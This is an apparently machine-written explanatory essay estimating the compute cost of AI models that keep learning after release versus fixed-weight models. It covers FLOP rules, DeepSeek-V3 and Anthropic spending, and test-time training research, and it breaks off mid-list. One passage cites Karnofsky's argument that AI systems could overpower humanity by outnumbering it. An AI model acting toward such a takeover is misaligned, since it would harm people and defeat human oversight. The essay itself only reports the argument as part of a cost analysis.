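# What it costs to run AI that keeps learning, compared with fixed-weight models, and what that means for self-improving AI

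## Models that stop learning at release and models that keep learning

A language model such as Claude or GPT is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its developer trains it, releases it, and then runs it for millions of people without changing it. In continual learning, a model keeps learning after release and retains what it learns from one task to the next. Researchers have studied continual learning for decades, mostly in small networks, and since 2025 it has been central to arguments about how far AI is from doing whole jobs.

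Continual learning also costs money. A company that trains a model once can spread the training cost over all the model's later use, while a company whose model keeps learning has to keep paying for training. The size of that continuing cost affects how many copies of an advanced AI a given stock of chips could run, and how fast an AI that works on improving AI could get better.

### Weights, training and inference

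A network's weights are the numbers inside it that determine what it does. The largest models probably have a trillion or more. Text enters the network as tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through many layers, and each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights and adds up the results. The last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next.

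Inference means running the model to produce output. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the computer uses these probabilities to pick one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights normally don't change during inference.

Training starts with the same computation and adds two steps. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The capital of Peru is Lima". In the forward pass, the network processes the words up to "is" and gives "Lima" a probability of, say, 20%. In the backward pass, the software works from the last layer back to the first and calculates, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made "Lima" more likely. The update then moves the weights slightly in the direction that helps. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Later in training they also use reinforcement learning, where the model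 generates attempts at a task (rollouts), a program or another model scores them, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Learning from rollouts still takes a forward pass, a backward pass and an update.

Two rules of thumb turn this into costs. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Let N be the number of active parameters, meaning the weights the model uses to process one token. In some models that is all of them. In sparse models, which send each token through only a few of their many blocks, it is a small part of the total. Then:

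- inference costs about 2N FLOP per token;
- training costs about 6N FLOP per token, of which the forward pass takes 2N and the backward pass 4N.

The forward pass, which processes a token, takes about 2 FLOP per active weight, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. The backward pass takes twice as much computation because it does two calculations of that size. One finds how each weight should change, and the other carries the error signal back to the previous layer. A model with 100 billion active weights therefore needs about 200 billion FLOP to process a token and 600 billion to learn from it, counting both passes. For a page of 1,000 tokens, the totals are about 2 × 10^14 and 6 × 10^14 FLOP.

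These figures are rough. They leave out most of the computation for attention (the part of the network that compares each token with earlier ones), which grows with the length of the text. They also leave out the arithmetic of the update itself, which adds little per token because it happens once for a large group of tokens. The gap in dollars can be smaller than the threefold gap in FLOP, because chips usually perform fewer useful operations per second when they generate text one token at a time than when they train.

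### Why a released model forgets a conversation

During a conversation, the text so far stays in the model's context window, which is the text it can take into account at once. Everything in the window influences the next answer, and this can look a lot like learning. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described writing an essay with a model passage by passage. The model's first few suggestions were bad, and Patel rewrote them. After about four paragraphs of corrections, it started to give good ones. When the session ended, the model lost everything it had picked up about Patel's taste.

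The model was working normally. The corrections were only ever in the context window, and the next session started with an empty window and the same weights as on release day. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a newsletter article from early 2026, points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't change its weights either. When chatbots seem to remember their users, it is because the product saves some information in a separate database, which the model later consults much as it would an attached file.

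Developers have reasons to keep a model's weights fixed after release. If a model changed with every piece of feedback, anyone could teach it something vile. New training also tends to overwrite what a model learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Fixed weights also mean that people use the same model the developer tested.

### From fixed weights to constant updates

AI systems range from fixed to continually learning. The important differences are which part of the system changes, how often it changes, and how much of the change remains after the task ends.

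| What changes | How often | What remains after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never | Nothing |
| Notes stored outside the weights | After any conversation or task | The notes, until someone deletes them |
| The weights, through a new version | Every few months | Whatever the developer puts into the next round of training |
| The weights, through a new version | Every few hours or days | Lessons from recent use |
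| The weights, while the model works | Within a single task | Often nothing, unless the system saves the changed weights |

The weights change fastest in the last row, but fast changes don't necessarily last, so this may not be the most complete form of learning. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and orders the ways a system can improve during use by how long the improvement lasts. When a model rereads and corrects its own answer, the improvement ends with the episode. Test-time training, which updates weights while the model works on an input, lasts for a session. Changes to the notes, tools and instructions around the model can accumulate indefinitely, so they can outlast test-time weight updates.

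*Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It counts learning during use as continual only if the system saves something that affects its later behaviour. Sampling fifty answers and choosing the best improves the reply to one question but leaves the system unchanged. The paper also compares how often systems update each store. They write to memory most often, interaction by interaction. They add skills (reusable procedures and tools) task by task, and they revise weights and standing instructions most slowly.

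The middle rows of the table cover what AI companies do with weights now. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke in February 2026 of model launches every few months. Each of those models has fixed weights until its successor arrives, but developers don't have to train the successor from scratch. The Transformer article overstates the work involved when it says that developers retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material. Hou and colleagues describe experiments in which models of up to 10 billion parameters were trained on large amounts of new text with almost no loss of performance on the old, provided that developers mixed in a little of the old text and carefully managed the size of the updates.

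Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has reported a shorter update cycle of about five hours. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), Patel imagines a general model that updates every day from millions of work sessions. At that pace, the division between training and inference starts to look like an arbitrary result of how companies organised the work, and Chen and colleagues expect it to give way to "a continuum of update timescales".

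By the 6N rule, the computing needed to update a model of a given size depends on how many tokens it trains on, not on how often its weights change. Daily updates on small, well-chosen samples can therefore cost less over a year than one big retraining, though frequent updates bring other expenses, such as testing each version.

### Pooled and separate learning

Who benefits from a correction also matters. Suppose a bakery and a car repair shop use the same AI bookkeeper, and the baker corrects it by explaining that the flour supplier sends two invoices for every delivery and only the second one counts.

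With separate learning, each business has its own weights, so the correction changes the bakery's weights but not the repair shop's. With pooled learning, the provider merges lessons from both businesses, and from thousands of others, into one set of weights that all of them use. The repair shop's bookkeeper may get better at spotting duplicate invoices, though learning the habits of one flour supplier does not help it.

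Pooling what a model learns from many users lets them share the cost of each update. If the model learns separately for each customer, each one needs its own update and its own set of weights to store and run. Patel said in August 2026 that merging many diverging versions back into one model may be the harder technical problem, but he expected someone to solve it eventually. The benefit would be large, because copies of a model could perhaps combine what they have learned in a way human workers can't, and one AI would in effect be learning every job at once.

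### Is continual learning needed, and is it near?

Patel started much of the recent argument with an essay on 2 June 2025 that called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He compared today's models to a series of saxophone students who each get one attempt and then leave written instructions for the next. No instructions, however good, would let a beginner play well on the first try. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a human does in any white-collar work. Someone who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied under the essay with even odds by the end of 2028, reasoning that AI would by then be speeding up AI research, so an advance that looks seven years away could arrive within months.

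Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that November. He argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. On this view, a first superintelligence might resemble a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little, and it would learn to be a programmer or a doctor after its release.

Anthropic's Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning is an easier problem than it looks. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted that it would get solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026, according to Transformer. In a December 2025 post, quoted by a reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel guessed that laboratories would release something called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level learning could take another five to ten years.

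Amodei and Patel debated the importance of continual learning in February 2026, again on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Amodei thought there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two, but doubted that it mattered much. He argued that training gives a model very broad knowledge, and that the context window lets it take in a million tokens about the job, which a person would need days or weeks to read. He said the two together "may just be enough". He cited programming, where Anthropic's engineers rarely complain that the model lacks a year's experience at the company, because it can read the code.

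Patel answers that programmers write nearly everything down, so the code serves as a memory that any newcomer can read. Few other jobs leave such a record. A video editor's sense of what an audience likes, for example, is mostly in the editor's head. If that is right, success in programming is weak evidence that long contexts will be enough in the rest of the economy, and the case for changing the weights is strongest in work that people find hard to put into words. Hou and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that notes and tools already do part of the job of continual learning, but that people still maintain many of them by hand and their contents transfer poorly to new settings.

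In August 2026, with four months left in the year covered by Douglas's forecast, Patel was still writing about continual learning as something to come. Whether the forecast counts as correct depends heavily on what "satisfying" means. A model updated every few hours does learn from use, but it falls well short of the standard that Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, described to the publication Transformer. His standard is a system that gathers its own training data from new experiences, works out what problem it faces, and keeps its old memories intact.

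Patel's expectations about AI as a whole have changed much more. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, November 2026) forecasts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel expects this because of the automation of AI research, but still holds that missing learning abilities make current models less productive. This bottleneck may matter less than it seemed to in 2025 if automated researchers can remove it, or if they can do their own work without those abilities.

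### Is training still a one-time cost?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised the question of how much computing continual learning would take in a reply to Patel's first essay. He estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP over a lifetime, about 3,000 times less than the 10^27 FLOP training runs then expected soon. If AI could learn as much from each experience as people do, with as little computing, existing chips would be enough for vastly superhuman systems almost immediately. If learning that well takes a great deal of computing, AI would reach that level more slowly.

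The developer of a fixed-weight model pays to train it once, so the training cost per use falls as people use the model more. The writer Holden Karnofsky relied on this when he estimated that the computers used to train a human-level AI could then run hundreds of millions of copies of it.

If a model never stops learning, part of its training cost recurs every day and grows with use. A system that learned from every token it processed would use 6N operations per token for training on top of 2N for inference, where N is the number of parameters, and adding users would not reduce the training compute per token. If the system's copies instead pooled a few useful lessons a day, the added cost might be negligible.

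## Estimating the cost of a model that is trained once

Any estimate of what continual learning adds to costs has to start with the cost of training a fixed-weight model and the cost of running it.

### How much use equals one training run

Suppose a developer trains a model with N active parameters on D tokens. By the rules of thumb above, the training run takes 6ND FLOP, and processing U tokens with the finished model takes 2NU. Use catches up with training when

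2NU = 6ND, which gives U = 3D.

So using a model takes as much computation as training it did once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. N cancels, so this ratio is the same for small and large models. The tokens processed include both those the model reads and those it writes. When someone pastes in a long contract and gets back a one-paragraph summary, almost all the computation goes into reading the contract.

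The 3D rule counts arithmetic, and the dollar version depends on how well the chips are used. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, convert one into the other like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for ordinary training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating text. If utilisation is 25% in training and 10% in everyday use, a token of training costs 1.2 times as much as a token of use (3 × 10 ÷ 25), and the total cost of use equals the cost of training after 1.2D tokens instead of 3D. Utilisation in everyday use depends a lot on how many requests a chip handles together (batching).

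### DeepSeek-V3's two bills

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Using the active parameters, the 6ND rule gives training compute of 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The run took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Almost all of that, $5.328 million, went to pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Extending the context window cost $238,000, and the final stage, which made the model useful as an assistant, cost $10,000.

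These numbers can also be used to check the 6ND rule. Dividing the rule's estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the pre-training hours gives about 340 trillion FLOP per second per chip. That is 35% of the H800's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, or 23% of the peak that Denain and Wu use for the faster 8-bit arithmetic DeepSeek partly relied on. Both percentages fall within the range they assume for training, so the 6ND estimate is at least consistent with the pre-training hours.

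In early 2025, DeepSeek published a description of its inference system. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reported that running the system cost $87,072 a day at the same $2 an hour per chip, which is the rent on about 1,800 chips working around the clock. Dividing the training bill by this daily cost gives 64 days, so after about two months at that level of use, DeepSeek would have spent as much on running the model as on training it.

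Both figures are incomplete. According to the technical report, the $5.576 million covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial runs. The $87,072 covers running both V3 and R1, a reasoning model served on the same system, but V3's training bill excludes any extra training R1 needed. The $87,072 also counts only chip rental, at one level of demand. With three times the traffic and the same efficiency, running costs would have matched the training bill in three weeks.

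List prices are a poor guide to either cost, and estimating the cost of learning from them would give a figure several times too high. V3's pre-training works out at 36 cents per million tokens, while DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of R1's output. If every token on the system had sold at R1's prices, revenue would have been $562,027 a day, enough to repay the training run in 12 days after paying for the chips. Analytics Vidhya noted that actual revenue was lower because the website and app were free, V3 was cheaper than R1, and the company gave discounts at night.

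### How many copies the training compute could run

Karnofsky turned the same comparison into a number of workers. His calculation is in a footnote to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, which argued that AI systems no smarter than people could still overpower humanity by outnumbering it. He took his framework from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation a transformative AI would need to train and to run. Karnofsky assumed 10^30 FLOP to train a human-level AI and 10^14 FLOP per second to run one copy. Then:

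- 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of running time;
- a year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds;
- 10^16 ÷ (3.15 × 10^7) is about 300 million copy-years.

The computation that produced the first such system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to around 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky assumed that running a copy takes a tenth of the computation in the biological anchors report's central estimate, and that training takes about ten times the computation the report expected to be available in 2036. He wrote that the report's central assumptions would have produced even more copies.

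In general, if training takes C FLOP and a copy needs R FLOP per second,

copy-years = C ÷ (R × 3.15 × 10^7).

For a language model, C is 6ND. A copy that processes s tokens per second needs R = 2Ns. Substituting both gives 3D ÷ (s × 3.15 × 10^7). The size of the model, N, cancels again, so the result depends only on the number of training tokens, D, and the speed of each copy, s.

This formula gives a much smaller number for DeepSeek-V3. If each copy reads and writes 20 tokens a second, the compute used to pre-train V3 could run about 70,000 copies for a year. For the training compute to run 300 million copies for a year at that speed, a developer would have to train on about 7 × 10^16 tokens, roughly 4,500 times as many as DeepSeek used. The estimate of hundreds of millions therefore depends on the assumption that human-level AI would take an extraordinary amount of compute to train compared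 with running it. Developers have increased training a great deal since V3, but 4,500 times is a very large increase.

Copy-years also don't measure how many copies can work at the same time, which depends on the length of the training run. V3's training would have taken about 57 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. Spreading 70,000 copy-years over 57 days gives about 450,000 copies at once, or about 220 per chip. This assumes the chips are as efficient when running copies as they are in training, which is optimistic.

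*The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, starts from the chips instead. It defines "powerful AI" partly by the claim that the resources used to train it could run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei ties the number to the size of the computing clusters that companies were expected to have by about 2027. One million instances at ten times human speed do as much work as 10 million at human speed, and a few million at a hundred times would match Karnofsky's total. But in the formula, a copy that processes ten times as many tokens per second needs ten times the computation, so a developer with a given set of chips must choose between more copies and faster ones.

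Both calculations assume that training ends and frees the hardware, which may not hold for a system that keeps improving itself through training.

### Dividing a budget between training and use

The calculation so far takes D as given, but developers choose how much to train based partly on how much they expect people to use the model. They can train a small model for much longer than usual so that each answer costs less. They can also train it on the outputs of a larger model, which is called distillation. Or they can spend less on training and more on running the model, by letting it reason at length or by generating many answers and checking which is best.

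Epoch AI built a simple model of this choice. Let T be the computation spent on training, I the computation spent on inference, and f(T, I) the useful output. The model rests on two assumptions:

- With the same trained model, twice the inference gives twice the output, because the developer can run twice as many copies. So f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where g(T) is how productive each unit of inference is.
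- Training can replace inference at a steady rate. If a developer cuts training by a factor of x, multiplying inference by x^c restores the old output. Epoch's earlier work suggested that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

Setting x equal to T reduces training to one unit, so the second assumption gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c). By the first assumption, this equals g(1) × I × T^c. Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I × T^c.

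Epoch's example starts with 10^26 FLOP each for training and inference, and assumes c = 1. Doubling only the inference doubles output, because twice as many copies can run. Doubling only the training also doubles output, because each copy gets more done with the same computation. Doubling both doubles the total computation and quadruples output. In general, doubling both multiplies output by 2^(1+c).

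Economists call this increasing returns to scale. It arises because every copy of a model benefits from the same training run, whereas each person a company hires has to be educated separately. Human economies also get increasing returns from research that makes everyone more productive, and AI systems could get them from both research and copying.

The argument depends on the tradeoff between training and inference, which Epoch says typically works over only a few orders of magnitude. This limit is only partly a problem, because a growing developer can expand training and inference together and keep the ratio between them within a fixed range. Eventually, though, more training stops helping with the task, and returns stop increasing. The assumption that twice as many copies do twice the work also seems weak to me for any job where the copies have to wait for each other or for the same experiment.

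The same formula shows how to divide a fixed budget. Let the budget be B, so that inference gets whatever training doesn't: I = B − T. Output is then proportional to (B − T) × T^c. It peaks where a little more training gains exactly as much as the lost inference costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives T = c(B − T), and so

T = B × c/(1 + c).

The best share for training is a third when c = 0.5, half when c = 1, and two thirds when c = 2. These shares apply to dollars as well as FLOP. If inference costs more per FLOP than training, the developer should buy less inference computation, but the shares of money going to training and inference stay the same.

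The peak is also fairly flat. With c = 1, a developer that put a third or two thirds of its budget into training would get 89% of the maximum output. One that put in a tenth would get 36%. A company can therefore do reasonably well without knowing c precisely, but it loses much of its potential output if it neglects either side.

One answer costs a tiny fraction of a training run, but the developer pays for training once and for billions of answers, so total spending on training and use can be about equal. If the two take the same number of FLOP, the model will process 3D tokens over its working life.

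Epoch AI also applied the formula to an imaginary economy in which AI systems make computer chips and all the new chips go back into AI. The example assumes that half the chips are used for training, a share chosen for illustration. With c = 1, growth keeps accelerating, because the growth rate doubles each time the number of chips and the accumulated training both double.

### What AI companies spend

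Anthropic's accounts became public in late 2026, when the company filed an S-1, the document US companies submit before selling shares to the public. The filing gives total spending on compute and the cost of serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated how the rest of the compute spending was divided.

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
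|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Training, research and internal use took about half of the total in early 2025 and two thirds a year later. Those shares would be optimal in Epoch's formula for c = 1 and c = 2, but they don't measure c. Some of the spending is inference, because it pays for Claude to work for Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic is also spending on future models, whose customers haven't arrived yet, and it reported that demand from existing customers exceeded the computing it had available. Still, the figures are far from what we would see if training were a small upfront expense and nearly all the money went on use.

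Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Before the filing, Epoch AI had used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference. Those estimates add up to $6.8 billion, reasonably close to the filing's total, with about 60% going to training and research and 40% to inference.

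Anthropic then spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year (The Tribune, *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, 2026). About $5.0 billion went on capacity rented at short notice, which the company said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). These rentals helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million, and Anthropic's adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15% (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026).

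A developer that added continual learning to its present workload would need extra chips, and extra chips at short notice cost more than the average chip it already has. Long contracts would lower the price, and Anthropic has signed many of them. Its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, total about $895.4 billion. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

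The final training run, which produces the released model, is a small part of "training and research" spending. Denain and Wu compared spending on final runs with all research and development compute spending at three companies. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs took 9.6% of about $5 billion. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they sold shares in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai. The rest went on work such as small-scale experiments, generating training data, and unreleased models. The estimates have wide error bars. They also compare dollars rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

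If Anthropic's proportions were similar, its final training runs would have cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026, less than the $2.38 billion it spent on serving customers. This is a guess based on other companies' ratios, but it explains how DeepSeek's cost of running its model could overtake the cost of training it in two months, while Anthropic spends more on research and training than on serving customers. DeepSeek's published training cost leaves out research. A model that kept learning after release would repeat the training many times, but wouldn't necessarily need new research for every update.

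### Longer reasoning and falling prices

The cost of using a model depends on how many tokens it needs for each task, and reasoning models need many. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this is shifting the cost of AI progress from training to use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his argument and replies to it.

Ord begins with reinforcement learning, which he thinks improves models mainly by letting them make good use of longer outputs, so a developer has to pay for those longer outputs to get the benefit. The developer pays again for every task, because each one needs its own long chain of reasoning.

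He also thinks reinforcement learning gives poor returns compared with letting a model think longer. His main evidence is a pair of charts showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, which OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%, roughly half as much. Matching the gain from inference would therefore take two hundredfold increases in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times as much.

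Epoch AI accepts much of this. When a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, extra thinking often looks like the cheaper way to improve its results. But the 10,000 figure is uncertain because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, there are few data points, and better algorithms can change the slope. In one later study of reinforcement learning, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one, though at a much smaller scale than o1.

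Epoch's main reply is that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 could do it with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the dollar cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold over a year. A task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $500 two years later at the fast end of Epoch's range, or $2,000 at the slow end.

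The trend may overstate the savings. Small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in messier work, and a model below a certain size probably can't be a capable general agent, however it is trained. Still, Anthropic's recent releases fit the trend. According to Tom's Hardware, the company says Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 through lower prices and better efficiency.

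Ord and Epoch are partly describing different customers. A customer who wants last year's abilities can wait and pay much less, but one who always wants the best model, as a laboratory using AI to do AI research would, keeps paying the high initial price for each new ability. Total spending can also rise while the price of each task falls. For example, Anthropic's bill for serving customers more than doubled from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026.

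Some methods that make answers cheaper add to the cost of training. Distillation, for example, requires extra training, which the developer has to pay for again with each new model it wants to compress.

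## Estimating the cost of updating the weights during use

A model that learns during use costs as much to serve as a fixed-weight model, plus the cost of its updates. The update cost depends mainly on how many of the tokens the model handles are also used for training, and how many times the model trains on them.

### The cost per token served

Suppose a model with N active parameters reads and writes tokens for its users, at 2N FLOP per token. The developer picks a share f of those tokens for training, and the model makes k training passes over each one. A training pass costs 6N, so learning adds an average of 6Nfk for every token served. The total is

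2N + 6Nfk = 2N(1 + 3fk).

If the model learns once from every token, f and k are both 1 and the compute per token is 8N, four times as much as with fixed weights. If it makes two passes over one token in a hundred, fk is 0.02 and learning adds 6% to the fixed-weight compute.

If the system keeps the intermediate results from the forward pass that served a token, it can train on that token by running only the backward pass, which takes 4N FLOPs. Serving every token and learning from it once then takes 6N FLOPs per token, three times the compute of a fixed-weight model. This works only the first time the system trains on a token, and only if the weights haven't changed since the token was served. A company that collects conversations by day and trains on them at night usually has to run the forward pass again.

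Adapters save more. The most common kind, LoRA, keeps each large weight matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product the model adds to it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in 2025 by a company that sells model training as a service, calculates the saving. In ordinary training, a matrix with d rows and d columns requires d² multiply-add operations per token for the forward pass and d² for each of the two calculations in the backward pass, or 3d² in total. LoRA skips nearly all of the calculation that finds how each weight should change, because the large matrix stays fixed. If the thin matrices have a width (or "rank") of R, the total is 2d² + 6dR. With d = 4,096 and R = 32, that is 68% of the operations in ordinary training.

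A training pass with an adapter therefore takes about 4N operations per token instead of 6N, and the formula becomes roughly 2N(1 + 2fk). Training once on every token triples the compute needed for serving, or doubles it if the system reuses the forward pass it already ran to serve the token.

In experiments on Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines found that adapters learned as well as full training on small and medium datasets, but fell behind when the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. A network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and a dataset contains at most about 1 bit of information per token. The largest adapter they list for an 8-billion-parameter model has 0.7 billion weights, so by this rule it could memorise about 1.4 billion tokens. That is plenty for one customer's documents, but far less than a popular model processes in a year.

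Reinforcement learning needs much less room. With the usual methods, the model learns about 1 bit from each attempt, however long the attempt is, so even the smallest adapters matched full training. But someone has to pay for the attempts. Let r be the number of rollout tokens that the model generates purely for learning, per token served. Each costs 2N to generate and 6N to train on once, which gives

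2N(1 + 3fk + 4r),

or 2N(1 + 2fk + 3r) with adapters. One practice token for every ten served adds 40% to the cost of serving, or 30% with an adapter. Conversations with real users can replace rollouts if the system has a way to score them, and they then count towards f instead.

### Three meanings of "comparable to training costs"

The claim that a learning model's running costs will approach its training costs can mean at least three different things.

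- **Per token:** serving a token and learning from it costs about as much as training on a token did, which is 6N. This happens when 1 + 3fk = 3, so fk = 2/3.
- **Per year:** a year of learning costs as much as the original training run.
- **Cumulatively:** all the learning since release has cost as much as the original training run.

If the model trained on D tokens before release and has served U tokens since, the cumulative costs are equal when 6N × fkU = 6ND, which gives

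fkU = D.

N cancels, as in the comparison between training and serving. The same equation gives the yearly comparison if U is the number of tokens served in a year.

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the model then serves 60 trillion tokens a year with fixed weights, each year of serving takes the same amount.

| | Fixed weights | Two passes over a tenth of tokens | One pass over every token |
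|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per token served | 2 × 10^11 | 3.2 × 10^11 | 8 × 10^11 |
| Compared with training on a token | 33% | 53% | 133% |
| A year's learning, compared with the original training | None | 60% | 300% |
| Time until learning has cost as much as the original training | Never | 20 months | 4 months |

If the model learns from a tenth of the tokens and makes two passes over them, running it still costs much less per token than training. But within two years, the developer will have spent as much on learning as on the original training run. With ten times as many users, the cost per token would stay the same, but a year of learning would cost six times as much as the original run.

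The developer can avoid that increase by training the model on a smaller share of the tokens as use grows. If the model trains once on one token in a thousand, learning adds 0.3% to the cost of serving. At the traffic in the example, the total cost of learning would take more than 300 years to match the cost of the original training. Researchers would need to test whether such a small sample teaches the model enough, and the methods they have tried need very different amounts of training.

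### Learning from a document while reading it

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses weight updates to replace part of attention, which takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. Its system, TTT-E2E, compares each token with only the latest 8,000 or so and stores information from earlier tokens in its weights.

TTT-E2E reads a document in batches of about 1,000 tokens. It predicts each token from the ones before it, measures its errors, updates its weights once, and reads the next batch with the new weights. When it generates text, it also updates after about every 1,000 tokens of output. The updates change only the MLP layers (which process each token separately) in the last quarter of the network. That quarter also has a second set of MLP layers that stay fixed, which protects what the model had already learned.

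TTT-E2E trains once on every token it reads but reuses the forward pass and runs the backward pass through only a quarter of the network. The formula implies that this takes at most 2N + N, or 1.5 times the compute of a forward pass, instead of four times.

The researchers tested models of up to 3 billion parameters on books. TTT-E2E predicted the text better than a model with full attention and kept that advantage up to 128,000 tokens, while two rival designs with a fixed-size memory did worse relative to full attention as the input grew. It also processed a 128,000-token input 2.7 times as fast as the full-attention model. Most of that speed must come from the shorter attention window. The updates still take time, but the result shows that they can take less than the full attention they replace.

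Updating fewer layers saves compute, but in a 24-layer model, updating only the last three was not enough to keep up with full attention on long texts. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve worked about as well. TTT-E2E also loses details. In a test with a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens of text, it found the passkey 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the full-attention model.

TTT-E2E also makes the original training more expensive. Tandon and colleagues simulate the model's later updates during training to find starting weights that improve quickly when updated. On texts of 8,000 tokens, this was 3.4 times slower than ordinary training, and developers do most of their training on short texts. The team suggested starting from an ordinary trained model and using the slower method only at the end, but had not tried this.

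*In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this preparation by adapting existing models. Each MLP block in a typical language model contains three large matrices of equal size, and the method updates only the last one, after every 512 to 1,024 tokens. It also skips the usual backward pass. The system builds a target from the tokens that come next, multiplies it by numbers already calculated in the forward pass, and adds the result to the matrix. That takes about as much arithmetic as using the matrix once. Even if the method updated every block, it would add less than a third of the arithmetic in a forward pass, plus a little for building the targets.

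To test the method, the team gave two copies of Qwen3-4B the same additional training on about 35 billion tokens, using the method in only one. They then evaluated both on RULER, a set of tests that measures how well models use long inputs.

| Input length | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| 64,000 tokens | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| 128,000 tokens | 74.8% | 77.0% |
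| 256,000 tokens | 41.7% | 43.9% |

Models with 8 and 14 billion parameters gained a modest 2 to 3 points at 64,000 tokens. Feng and colleagues also measured memory use and reading speed, and describe the overhead as negligible. The additional training took as much computation as reading about 105 billion tokens, but the comparison model needed it too.

Training on less of the text also reduces compute. In *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the model picks out the relevant passages and then trains only on those, which makes f smaller. Choosing the passages takes time, so the method is slower than some alternatives on shorter inputs, but on longer inputs it needs less compute than comparable methods.

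Feng and colleagues' system resets its weights at the end of each document, so it uses compute to learn but keeps nothing it has learned. It therefore doesn't meet Hou and colleagues' standard for continual learning, which requires that what a system learns affect later tasks.

### Rewriting a text before learning from it

Keeping a fact for later is harder than using it while the text is at hand. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, tested this with SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training data. It works like this:

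1. The model reads a short passage and writes a list of implications, such as restatements and consequences.
2. The system trains an adapter on the list.
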